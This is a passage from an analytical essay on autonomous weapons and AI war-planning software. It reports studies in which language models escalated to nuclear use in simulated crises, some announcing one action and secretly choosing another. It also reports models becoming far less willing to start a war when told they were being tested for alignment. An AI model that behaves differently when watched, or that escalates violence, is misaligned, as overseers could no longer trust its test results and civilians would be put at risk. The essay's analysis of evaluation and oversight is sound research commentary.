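All these comparisons also assume that the army fights the same war either way. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, concedes that robots could make war more likely, since leaders who expect fewer deaths have less reason to avoid it. This effect is similar to induced travel. If robots cut the deaths in each war by 30 percent, wars have to become only 43 percent more common to cancel the gain. Müller thinks the effect will be temporary because the risk of war falls again once the other side has the same weapons. That is doubtful, because if both sides can fight for months and lose mostly machines, war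 carries less political risk for both of them.

### What machines could prevent

The American officials in Geneva named several causes of civilian deaths that better technology might address: commanders do not know that civilians are present, mistake civilians for fighters, or have to shoot back immediately when attacked.

Investigations of American air strikes support this. Azmat Khan of the *New York Times* compared the military's own files on civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria with what she found at strike sites. The military had attributed 4 percent of its cases to mistaking civilians for fighters. At the sites her team visited, such mistakes contributed to 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured.

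In August 2021 an American drone crew followed an aid worker's Toyota through Kabul for hours, believing he was preparing a bombing, and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force investigator blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found that video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The military had the hospital's coordinates on a list of places not to strike, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the list.

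Machines could plausibly have prevented both attacks without being autonomous weapons. Software could have flagged the child, and a gun that checked its aim against the list could have blocked the shots at the hospital. A person could still choose every target. Arkin himself suggests weapons that determine when not to fire. Such a veto would provide much of the humanitarian benefit, and a mistaken veto would usually do less harm to civilians than a mistaken attack, although soldiers who needed the support could die.

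The operator of a remotely controlled robot can also wait at a checkpoint without fearing for their life. Full autonomy mainly adds speed and the ability to work without a radio link. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, notes that submarines have to stay out of contact to avoid detection and that an enemy can jam a drone's signals. These are strong military reasons for autonomy, but they have little to do with protecting civilians.

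Some civilian deaths are not mistakes. The law of war lets commanders attack a military target even if they expect to kill civilians, provided the number is not excessive compared with the military advantage. If a commander decides that ten civilian deaths are acceptable, a more obedient weapon will not save those ten people. It also will not save people whom a government wants to massacre. Müller writes that robots do not intentionally commit war crimes "unless programmed to do so", but that exception is large, because a government could program robots to carry out massacres that human soldiers sometimes refuse to commit.

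### What field experience shows

Waymo's record convinces people because outsiders can count its crashes and compare them with those of human drivers on the same streets. No army publishes similar data for autonomous weapons. In a discussion published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2020), even Work agreed with the defense analyst Paul Scharre that there was still no public example of AI measurably improving a military process. Armies have used far more AI since then, but they keep most of the results secret.

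Even without secrecy, a weapon's safety would be hard to establish. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it wrongly kills civilians in fewer than 1 percent of its attacks would take about 300 attacks in a row without such a death, and someone would have to visit each site to check. Those attacks would also have to resemble future ones. Simpson and Müller expect enemies to learn quickly which camouflage fools the robots, and to use civilians as shields. A weapon's good record can therefore go out of date in weeks, which is less of a risk for a Waymo because nobody redesigns streets to make it crash.

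The best public evidence comes from the Patriot, an American air-defence system that Arkin lists as an autonomous weapon already in service. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its software could identify a threat and recommend or start an attack. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. The software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal was not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet, killing the pilot, after misclassifying it as a ballistic missile.

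The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reported that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two friendly planes, or about one in every 20,500 flights. That is a low error rate, but because there were so few missiles, the two planes made up 18 percent of the 11 targets in these figures. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2 percent. At the same error rate per flight, a much larger share of a weapon's targets will be friendly when real threats are rare. Developers who quote a single accuracy figure for a weapon leave out how often it will meet a real threat.

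The Patriot may still have saved more people than it killed, since nobody knows how many would have died if those nine missiles had landed. People also make this kind of error. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing 26. The Patriot incidents are therefore stronger evidence against relying on a person to catch the machine's mistakes than they are evidence that people would have done better. The board recommended giving operators more control, but a crew with one minute and no independent view of the target has little information beyond what is on the screen.

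Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that the burden of proof is on their opponents. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that prohibitionists claim to know, before any testing, that every autonomous weapon must break the law of war, and that a single plausible counterexample refutes them. This is correct, and a gun that shoots only at incoming missiles far out at sea is such a counterexample. Sparrow, who wants a ban, also agrees that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. But showing that an autonomous weapon can be lawful does not show that delaying one causes deaths. Anyone who blames campaigners for deaths has to show that a particular weapon would have prevented them.

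The evidence is likely to differ greatly by setting. Tanks, warships and aircraft have distinctive shapes and heat signatures, and there are few civilians underwater or in air-to-air combat. In a town, a weapon may have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella. Even identifying a rifle correctly may not be enough, because in some countries many civilians carry guns. The weapon would also have to recognise a wounded soldier who can no longer fight but has not been able to surrender.

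### Who is responsible when a robot kills

Before he and Howard compared human drivers to drunk robots, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Killer Robots* (2007) who should stand trial if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime, such as bombing surrendering soldiers. He rejected three candidates. The designers built the machine to make its own choices, so they could not predict this one. The commander ordered it into battle but did not order the crime. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing.

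Simpson and Müller reply that a person who gives a weapon to something unfit to use it is responsible for the result. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, armed children in central Africa and is responsible for the people they killed, even though the children made choices of their own.

Simpson and Müller also argue that societies already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, and Simpson and Müller call this required reliability the bridge's tolerance level. If a bridge built for five tons collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the builder is to blame. But nobody is to blame if a sound bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, because making it stronger would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.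 Regulators likewise judge a drug by its rate of side effects across all patients, not by a single bad reaction. Simpson and Müller would have governments set a tolerance level for autonomous weapons in the same way. Their hypothetical example is a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants. Officials would be to blame for setting the standard too low, manufacturers for failing to meet it, and commanders for using the weapon outside its limits.

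This is a good answer to the claim that responsibility must disappear, but it is weaker in practice because a tolerance level is useful only if someone can measure whether the weapon meets it. A bridge inspector can test concrete, but nobody outside the military can test a secret weapon against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The attacking government would also set the standard, and the civilians at risk would have no say in it.

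Müller adds that robots could make it easier to hold people responsible, since they can record everything their sensors detect and every order they receive. Accountability is weak when humans make the decisions. The Pentagon, for example, disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike. But records help only if investigators can get them. Cruise had video of its car dragging a pedestrian and still omitted this from its written reports, and an army can classify its recordings. A government that claims this advantage for its weapons should agree in advance to preserve the data and show them to an independent investigator.

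### Respect for the people killed

By 2016 Sparrow had accepted that autonomous weapons might distinguish targets better than people in some settings, but he argued that this might not be enough to justify deploying them. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no defence that other soldiers kill three. He suggested that armies owe civilians perfect care, even though soldiers seldom achieve it, and that an army should not deploy a machine it expects to fall short of that standard.

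Perfection is a sensible standard for judging what a soldier tries to do, but a poor one for choosing between weapons. Commanders also expect some of their soldiers to make mistakes, and a standard that ruled out sending them for that reason would rule out nearly all war. Sparrow's best response is that a commander can demand perfect conduct from a person but cannot demand anything of a machine. That difference matters morally, but it might not be very persuasive to the civilians whom the better weapon would have spared.

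Sparrow rejects appeals to what those civilians want. He argues that people who say they would rather face robots than badly trained soldiers are choosing under threat, so their consent does not justify attacking them. He is right that it does not justify the attack, but if the attack will happen anyway, their preference is still a good reason to use the less dangerous weapon.

His deeper objection concerns the enemy soldiers the weapon is meant to kill. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even in war people must relate to their enemies as human beings, and that a machine's decision to kill involves no such relationship. But he acknowledges that if the robot is only a tool, the commander who launches it does the killing, just as an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away kills people without knowing who they are. Most people do not think this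 makes cruise missiles wrong.

Sparrow therefore bases his conclusion partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse, for example, causes no pain but is a war crime because it expresses contempt. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and argues that sending robots to kill people treats them "like vermin". Human Rights Watch (2018) made a related legal point in Geneva, that the Martens Clause, a provision in several treaties on the law of war, requires states to consider the moral implications of new technology that no specific law covers.

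Simpson and Müller expect the revulsion to fade as robots become ordinary, much as people got used to artillery and self-checkout machines. They may be right, but people have not got used to poison gas, partly because a treaty kept it rare. The revulsion could fade or last, and a ban would influence which happens. The objection is strong enough to count against a weapon that offers civilians little or no extra safety. If a weapon reliably halved civilian deaths, its opponents would have to explain why sparing enemy soldiers an insult justifies letting more civilians die. The objection does not apply to a weapon that shoots down missiles.

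### When delay costs advantage

Military leaders often make a different argument for speed, which is that delay harms a country by letting its rivals get ahead. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, made this argument in an AI strategy dated 9 January. Its head, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what people intend. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, and Hegseth gave a speech on the subject three days later.

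Hegseth ordered the department to arrange for new commercial models to reach its users within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy covers office software for three million people as well as AI for choosing targets and planning campaigns. The same judgment about risk is unlikely to be right for both an office assistant that wastes time when it fails and a weapon that may kill the wrong people.

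The humanitarian argument depends on how many civilians die with and without the weapon, while Hegseth's depends on what rivals do. A weapon could help win a war despite being worse than soldiers at sparing civilians, or be better at sparing them without affecting who wins. To show that a delay is dangerous, Hegseth would need evidence of how close rivals are, how much of a lead would be lost during a few months of testing, and whether that lead would deter or decide a war.

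Suppose that six months of tests would raise the chance of losing a war from 2 percent to 2.1 percent, and that defeat would kill 100,000 people. The delay would then cause 100 deaths on average. If the tests also cut the chance of a fault that kills 5,000 people from 5 percent to 1 percent, they would prevent 200 deaths on average. The army should then wait for the tests, unless the delay would raise the chance of defeat to something like 2.5 percent, which would mean 500 deaths on average. Hegseth may have secret intelligence about such risks, but he published no estimate of them.

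Speed also has a different effect in an arms race. Two cities that admit safe robotaxis will both have fewer crashes, but if two armies skip their tests to get ahead of each other, neither gains a lead and both end up with less reliable weapons. Dastin and Dave report that a Microsoft member of Work's commission warned that pressure to build fast-reacting machines could escalate conflicts. The usual reply is that one country's restraint will not stop the others, which is often true and is a good reason to seek an agreement that binds them all.

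Testing can itself give an army an advantage by catching errors that would weaken it, such as an air-defence system shooting down its own side's aircraft. Hegseth wants units to learn by using AI and reporting problems within days, which can work well for software that sorts supplies. But a weapon deployed in peacetime does not face a real enemy among civilians, so its users may learn very little about its worst errors until a war starts.

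### Bans, contracts and the Geneva talks

Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of company policies that limit lawful military uses. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute with the government over this. As The Next Web reported in October 2026, Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

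A federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

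The cost-of-delay argument also applies to Anthropic, because it wanted to withhold Claude from certain uses. In the humanitarian version, the company would be responsible for lives lost to the delay only if Claude would have chosen targets better than the people and software it would have replaced, and nobody has published evidence of that. In Hegseth's version, the loss depends on whether another company would supply a comparable model. If one would, Anthropic's refusal delays the military very little.

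Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). On 21 November 2026 they agreed to develop rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the treaty's 128 members could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

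Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines as proof that countries can give up a useful weapon, but the treaty is mixed evidence. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a ban, suggested a more promising approach when he answered Work in 2019. He mainly fears that a few people could commit mass murder by releasing huge numbers of cheap drones, and he acknowledged that this objection does not apply to undersea weapons or fighter aircraft. He challenged Work to propose treaty language that would allow the beneficial uses and prevent weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators could, for example, allow machines to shoot down missiles on their own but require a person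 to approve each attack on people. That would keep the uses with the strongest humanitarian case and delay only those for which nobody has shown that delay leads to civilian deaths. The talks themselves do not delay any weapons, because the November agreement does not stop any country from deploying them while the experts write the rules.

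## Whether overriding a machine's war plan costs lives

War planners decide what a campaign should achieve, which forces to send, and when and in what order to attack, so their mistakes can kill far more people than those of an air-defence crew deciding whether to fire at one object. If software came to plan wars better than generals do, a general who rejected its plan might cause thousands of deaths that following it would have prevented. According to the cost-of-delay argument, the general would be responsible for those deaths.

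### The case for AI command

Robert Sparrow wants a ban on autonomous weapons, but he has also helped write the best case for letting machines command soldiers. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) build on Paul Scharre's comparison of a person directing robots to a centaur, which has a human head on a horse's body. They expect armies to produce more minotaurs, with a machine directing people, like a bull's head on a human body. Software has improved at choosing targets and routes much faster than robots have improved at crossing mud, loading shells or clearing buildings, so an army may find officers easier to replace than infantry. In Amazon's warehouses, software already decides where to store the goods and tells workers what to fetch, and the workers could not find anything without it.

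Sparrow and Henschke then consider soldiers whose headsets combine information from drones, satellites and other troops. They argue that once the software is good enough, soldiers who prefer their own judgment will endanger themselves and everyone around them, and the software's advice will effectively become an order. They see good moral reasons to accept this. Better information would help soldiers avoid firing on their own side, and commanders owe their troops protection from needless risk. An army with a just cause also has a strong reason to be as powerful as it can, which might eventually mean replacing generals with software.

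The appeal to a just cause is the weakest of these reasons, because most armies believe they have one. A general fighting an unjust war who obeyed excellent software would win it sooner. The duties to avoid friendly fire and needless risk are more convincing, but they protect the army's own soldiers, not civilians.

Some people fear that an AI general would use soldiers as cannon fodder, for example by sending them ahead to clear the way for a more powerful machine. Sparrow and Henschke reply that a fear of wasted lives is a doubt about how well the software works, which a record of winning battles with fewer losses should remove. A follower of Kant might object that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to die. Someone might object similarly from republican political theory, which holds that people are unfree when someone has arbitrary power over them, because a machine cannot exchange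 reasons with the soldiers it commands. Sparrow and Henschke answer that soldiers are in much the same position under human officers. Soldiers agree to serve a larger purpose when they enlist, and military necessity sometimes forces officers to give orders they could not justify to the soldiers concerned.

That answer works better for volunteers than for conscripts. It also depends on someone being responsible for the orders, and Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign that responsibility to a person further up the chain of command. They still find it hard to avoid the sense that something is wrong with giving machines the authority to send people to their deaths, but they call the military case for doing so "remarkably strong".

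The argument depends on the software being good enough. An army could find out whether a headset detects ambushes by counting the ones it missed, but would have much more trouble finding out whether software can run a campaign. Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that AI generals are not yet feasible, because simulations do not represent weapons, terrain and local people accurately enough.

### What planning software does now

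American forces already use AI in many parts of planning. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. During the same war, technical experts prototyped dozens of apps alongside US Transportation Command staff, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer tool meant to give commanders new targets almost at once. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which is an advertisement, cites a project at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe.

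The Air Force has published more useful figures from a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, human staff and software planned strikes from a list of targets and an inventory of available aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, which is 400 times faster per plan. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the software's plans would not have worked, but the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software as about as accurate as the staff.

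The third experiment favoured the software much more clearly. Nellis Air Force Base reported that people took around 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable, while the best software took less than a minute and 97 percent of its plans were viable. An Air Force colonel said his team saw no hallucinations, but Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

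If those figures are right, an officer who rejects the best software's plan and writes a new one has a 48 percent chance of ending up with a viable plan. That helps only if the rejected plan was even less likely to be viable, and 97 percent of the software's plans are viable. The officer would have to be about 35 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one, and few people are that discerning. But an officer can also reject a plan and ask the software for another, which takes seconds and helps even if the officer is only slightly better than chance at spotting bad plans.

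The figures therefore give some support to a duty to use such software for planning air strikes, but they do not measure how many people a plan would kill. A plan counts as viable if it could work with the available aircraft, fuel and time, even if the attack itself is a terrible idea.

### What language models do in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues used war games to study how language models handle the larger decisions. They had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of different countries, while another model described the consequences of their choices. The options ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence.

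Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate experiment with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's action, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the player who had made the choice knew it was an accident.

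| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a simulated accident, though it had already chosen extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options in 329 turns. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other side backed down only 25 percent of the time. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games and never won. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent.

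Payne's setup encouraged some of this. Every game had a winner, one side's leader liked taking risks, and in some scenarios a country could lose its allies by backing down. No people played the same games, so the results do not show that human leaders would have done better. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with people in other simulated crises and found that both chose more severe actions as a crisis went on. The people were in the middle of the range, and some models varied much more.

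Other experiments suggest that a model may not give a consistent recommendation to override. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying which real country had the leading role. They asked each question five times, shuffled the order of the answer choices, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that chose threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. All five responses to a question matched only 43 percent of the time, and at least four matched 67 percent of the time.

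Some of that variation is harmless, because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and had no correct answer. But it matters for overrides, because a general who rejects a model's plan may be choosing what the model would have recommended if asked again.

The wording of a question can matter just as much. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models advised a country that could destroy its rival without risking retaliation. The experiment varied only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

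*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the prompts began with a statement that the model was taking a test of its alignment with human values. Adding this statement made every model less willing and lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the statement, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, and there was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths.

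A general who relied on test results would want to know that the software reasons the same way when nobody mentions a test. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, however, and a single number is a crude substitute for a war plan.

### The five premises on roads and in war

The cost-of-delay argument has the same premises for a war plan as for a robotaxi, but the evidence is very different.

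| Premise | Waymo on city streets | Software that plans wars |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is safer | Far fewer injuries, whoever does the counting | Depends on the aim of the war and on whose deaths count |
| The evidence shows it | Hundreds of millions of miles | Few wars, and decisions that depend on one another |
| The advantage survives wide use | Other road users seldom try to defeat the cars | Enemies adapt, and have planning software of their own |
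| No alternative would save the same lives sooner | Cities can admit the cars and also slow traffic | Not attacking may save more lives than any plan |
| Those who refuse it are answerable | Crash rates give a fair estimate of the cost | Nobody sees what the rejected plan would have done |

Suppose software proposes an attack that would kill 100 of the army's own soldiers and 1,000 civilians. The general prefers a slower attack that would kill 160 soldiers and 400 civilians. Overriding the software would cause 60 more soldiers and 600 fewer civilians to die. The software's plan is better only if one soldier's life counts for more than ten civilians' lives. If nobody chooses that number openly, it will come from the software's developers or its training data. The general may agree with every forecast in the plan and still have a good reason to reject it, just as a judge can accept a prediction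 about a defendant but reject the recommendation to demand bail.

Proof is even harder to get. By the arithmetic used for fatal crashes, showing with 95 percent confidence that software makes a disastrous decision less than once in 1,000 times requires about 3,000 independent decisions without a disaster. The thousands of decisions in a single campaign are not independent. If the planners wrongly believe that the enemy's army will collapse after a week, their choices about fuel, reserves and routes may all fail together. If each campaign counted as one test and a country fought one every ten years, the testing would take about 30,000 years.

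Simulations can supply thousands of campaigns in an afternoon, but they are built on their designers' beliefs about the enemy. Software can learn to win a simulated war by exploiting an assumption that is false in a real one.

Even software with a good record might do worse once both sides had such software. An enemy who obtained a copy could run it, see which plan it recommended and prepare for that plan. A general who always followed its plans would then be easy to predict, so an occasional override might save lives even if the software's plan looked slightly better.

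Two planning systems may also react badly to each other. When Payne had Claude play against a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns against its own copy. These single games are weak evidence about either model, but they show that a planner's results depend heavily on the opposing planner. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports experts' warnings about fast and reckless enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight. This is a reason to have software that can keep up, but also to keep someone who can slow the exchange down, because two systems that each respond within seconds could turn an accident into a war before any government had discussed it.

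Better planning could also lead to more wars by making governments expect to win with few losses, as robots that kept soldiers out of danger might. Deaths in those additional wars would offset some or all of the lives saved in each war.

The premise about alternatives fails more often in war than on the roads. People will travel whether or not a city admits robotaxis, but a government can often negotiate, wait or accept a loss instead of attacking. The software in the Air Force experiment started with a list of targets to strike, so leaving them alone was not one of its options. In Payne's games, concessions were among the options, but the models didn't choose them. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, by contrast, Gemini chose not to escalate 58 percent of the time, though it also recommended using nuclear weapons in 1.9 percent of its answers, more often than any other model.

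A commander may never learn that a peaceful option existed. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) points out that AI increasingly filters the information and options that reach commanders. If software presents only ten ways to attack, a commander who rejects nine of them will still attack. An army could fix this fairly easily by requiring every set of plans to include the option of not attacking, with an estimate of what would follow.

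The war with Iran is a warning against judging war plans by how fast they are made. John Arquilla, who writes about military strategy, concludes that strategic air power failed again despite help from AI (Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*). This is one critic's view of a recent war, but if he is right, faster planning made a poor strategy more efficient. A general would then have been correct to reject even an excellent list of targets on the grounds that bombing would not achieve the war's aim.

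Nobody observes the outcome of a plan that a general has rejected. Researchers could compare bail judges who saw similar defendants, but they cannot repeat a battle to compare war plans. The only evidence left is the software's own forecast, which tends to overstate how well the plan would have worked.

In the Air Force's second DASH experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. Suppose that each of 300 plans would actually kill 100 people, and that the forecasts contain independent errors of typically 20 deaths in either direction. The lowest forecast would be about 42 deaths, entirely by luck. If the general chose another plan and 100 people died, the override would appear to have caused 58 extra deaths, although it caused none. This false difference grows as a program generates more plans. Investigators can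 correct for it if they know how accurate the forecasts usually are, which is one more reason to keep records of the forecasts.

### Human commanders have not proved themselves either

Defenders of AI command can answer much of this by pointing out that generals are unproven too. No general has made 3,000 independent strategic decisions without a disaster. Most reach high command with little experience of large wars, and the few with a string of victories may have been lucky. A planner who failed in 60 percent of campaigns would still have about a 6 percent chance of winning three in a row, so an army with many generals would probably have one who did so by luck. An army that demanded near-certainty from software but only a good career from a general would keep a worse planner for no good reason.

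The reply is right that the software only has to be better than the staff it would replace, and a staff whose plans are viable 48 percent of the time does not set a very high baseline. But the reply shows only that people are ignorant about both planners. If nobody knows which one loses fewer lives, nobody can say whether a general who overrides the software has lost lives or saved them.

Generals also differ from one another more than copies of a program do. If one commander badly misjudges the enemy, others may notice, and the government can dismiss that commander. Commands that all use the same software may all misjudge the enemy in the same way. Officers who attended the same staff college can share a mistake too, so the difference is one of degree.

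The cost-of-delay argument is much stronger in the parts of war where people can count results. Planners can check whether supplies arrived on time, how many people an evacuation got out each hour, and how many died waiting. Air-defence crews can count the missiles that got through and, as with the Patriot, the friendly aircraft they shot down.

The war with Iran may have produced a good example. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, testified that his staff used AI to turn top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats into a form that aircrews and drone operators had clearance to see (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). The software took two or three seconds, while people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes. An aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour covers 100 miles in 20 minutes, so during the delay it could easily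 fly into range of a missile that somebody had already detected.

Conley told senators that his data showed the tool had saved many aircraft. Some of these were drones, which carry no crew. Outsiders cannot check his claim, but the Air Force could, by comparing where aircraft were heading when the warning arrived with where Iranian missiles turned out to be. If he is right, an officer who insisted on the old process out of habit would be to blame for endangering crews without good reason. The officer might still have reason to check for errors, because software that removes secret details can also remove something a pilot needs.

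### Petrov's override

In the most famous military override, an officer rejected a warning of the kind that war plans depend on. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The alarm was false because the system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

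Petrov later said that he had been only about half sure the alarm was false, but a false alarm was more likely than that. If a warning system gives one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once a century, 100 of every 101 alarms are false, even if the system never misses an attack. Waiting would also have done fairly little harm if the attack had been real, because ground radar would have detected the missiles some minutes later. An override that might prevent a nuclear war, and that delays the response by a few minutes if it is mistaken, is worthwhile even if it is seldom right.

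The same reasoning does not support an officer who wants to attack when the software recommends waiting. That override risks the catastrophe that Petrov's override avoided, so it should require much stronger evidence. An army's rules could let one officer stop an attack but require several to start one against the software's advice.

Petrov's case alone cannot show how often officers' doubts are correct. Earlier in the same month, Soviet commanders had mistaken a Korean airliner for a spy plane and ordered a fighter to shoot it down, killing all 269 people on board. Nobody knows how many lives Petrov saved, because he could not launch missiles himself and his superiors might have ignored the alarm even if he had reported it as real. The case does prove that a warning system can fail when the stakes are as high as they could be, and that a person with independent information can notice. The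 historical record is also biased towards cases that ended well, because a nuclear war started by a false alarm might have left nobody to record it.

In spring 2026 the American military came close to acting on a false intelligence report that AI had helped to produce. The report described a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Planning software that received such a report could have produced a plan for stopping the wrong ship, and an officer who looked only at the plan would have found nothing wrong with it. Petrov had radar to check against the satellites, and a commander who is supposed to catch a machine's mistakes also needs information that did not pass through the same machine.

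### What shadow testing could show

An army could learn a lot about planning software by running it alongside the human staff without acting on its plans. Before each operation, the software would record its forecasts of when convoys would arrive, how much fuel they would use, how many civilians would be near a target and what the enemy would do next. Officers would then compare them with what happened. For routine matters such as deliveries, the software could make 3,000 forecasts in a few weeks, though forecasts about convoys on the same road would not be fully independent.

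Unlike a formal test, running the software in the background would also give it the same messages as in real use, with no sign that anyone was assessing its values. If its advice about civilian deaths was much harsher than in the laboratory, the army would find out before relying on it.

The army should also record every case in which the staff disagreed with the software's plan, with the reasons for each side's plan. After the war, investigators could use captured documents and interviews to find out which plan was based on a more accurate view of the enemy. A separate group of officers could judge the rival plans without knowing which came from the software. These reviews would show whether the staff's objections were usually sound, which matters more for judging overrides than the software's average score.

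For small decisions that are easy to reverse, the army could run a real experiment, like the randomised trial of bail recommendations in Wisconsin. If the staff and the software propose different routes for a supply convoy, and both seem safe, the army could choose between them at random and count delays and losses. After several hundred convoys, the results would show which planner was better.

Neither method can test the plan for a whole war. Once the army follows the general's plan, the enemy responds to that plan, and analysts can only guess how it would have responded to the software's. A government also cannot start and stop an invasion every other week to compare results. Good forecasts of the enemy's next move would make the software's larger predictions more believable, just as Waymo's low injury rate makes it more likely that its cars also kill fewer people. But a program could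 predict supply needs, weather and troop movements very well and still be wrong about whether a population will surrender.

### A task or a government

In November 2026 AI executives argued publicly about how much decision-making people should hand to machines. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view used the example of self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show the cars are safer, people should drive far less, if at all. As Mills describes their thinking, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse control to a machine that prevents disasters better than any person could.

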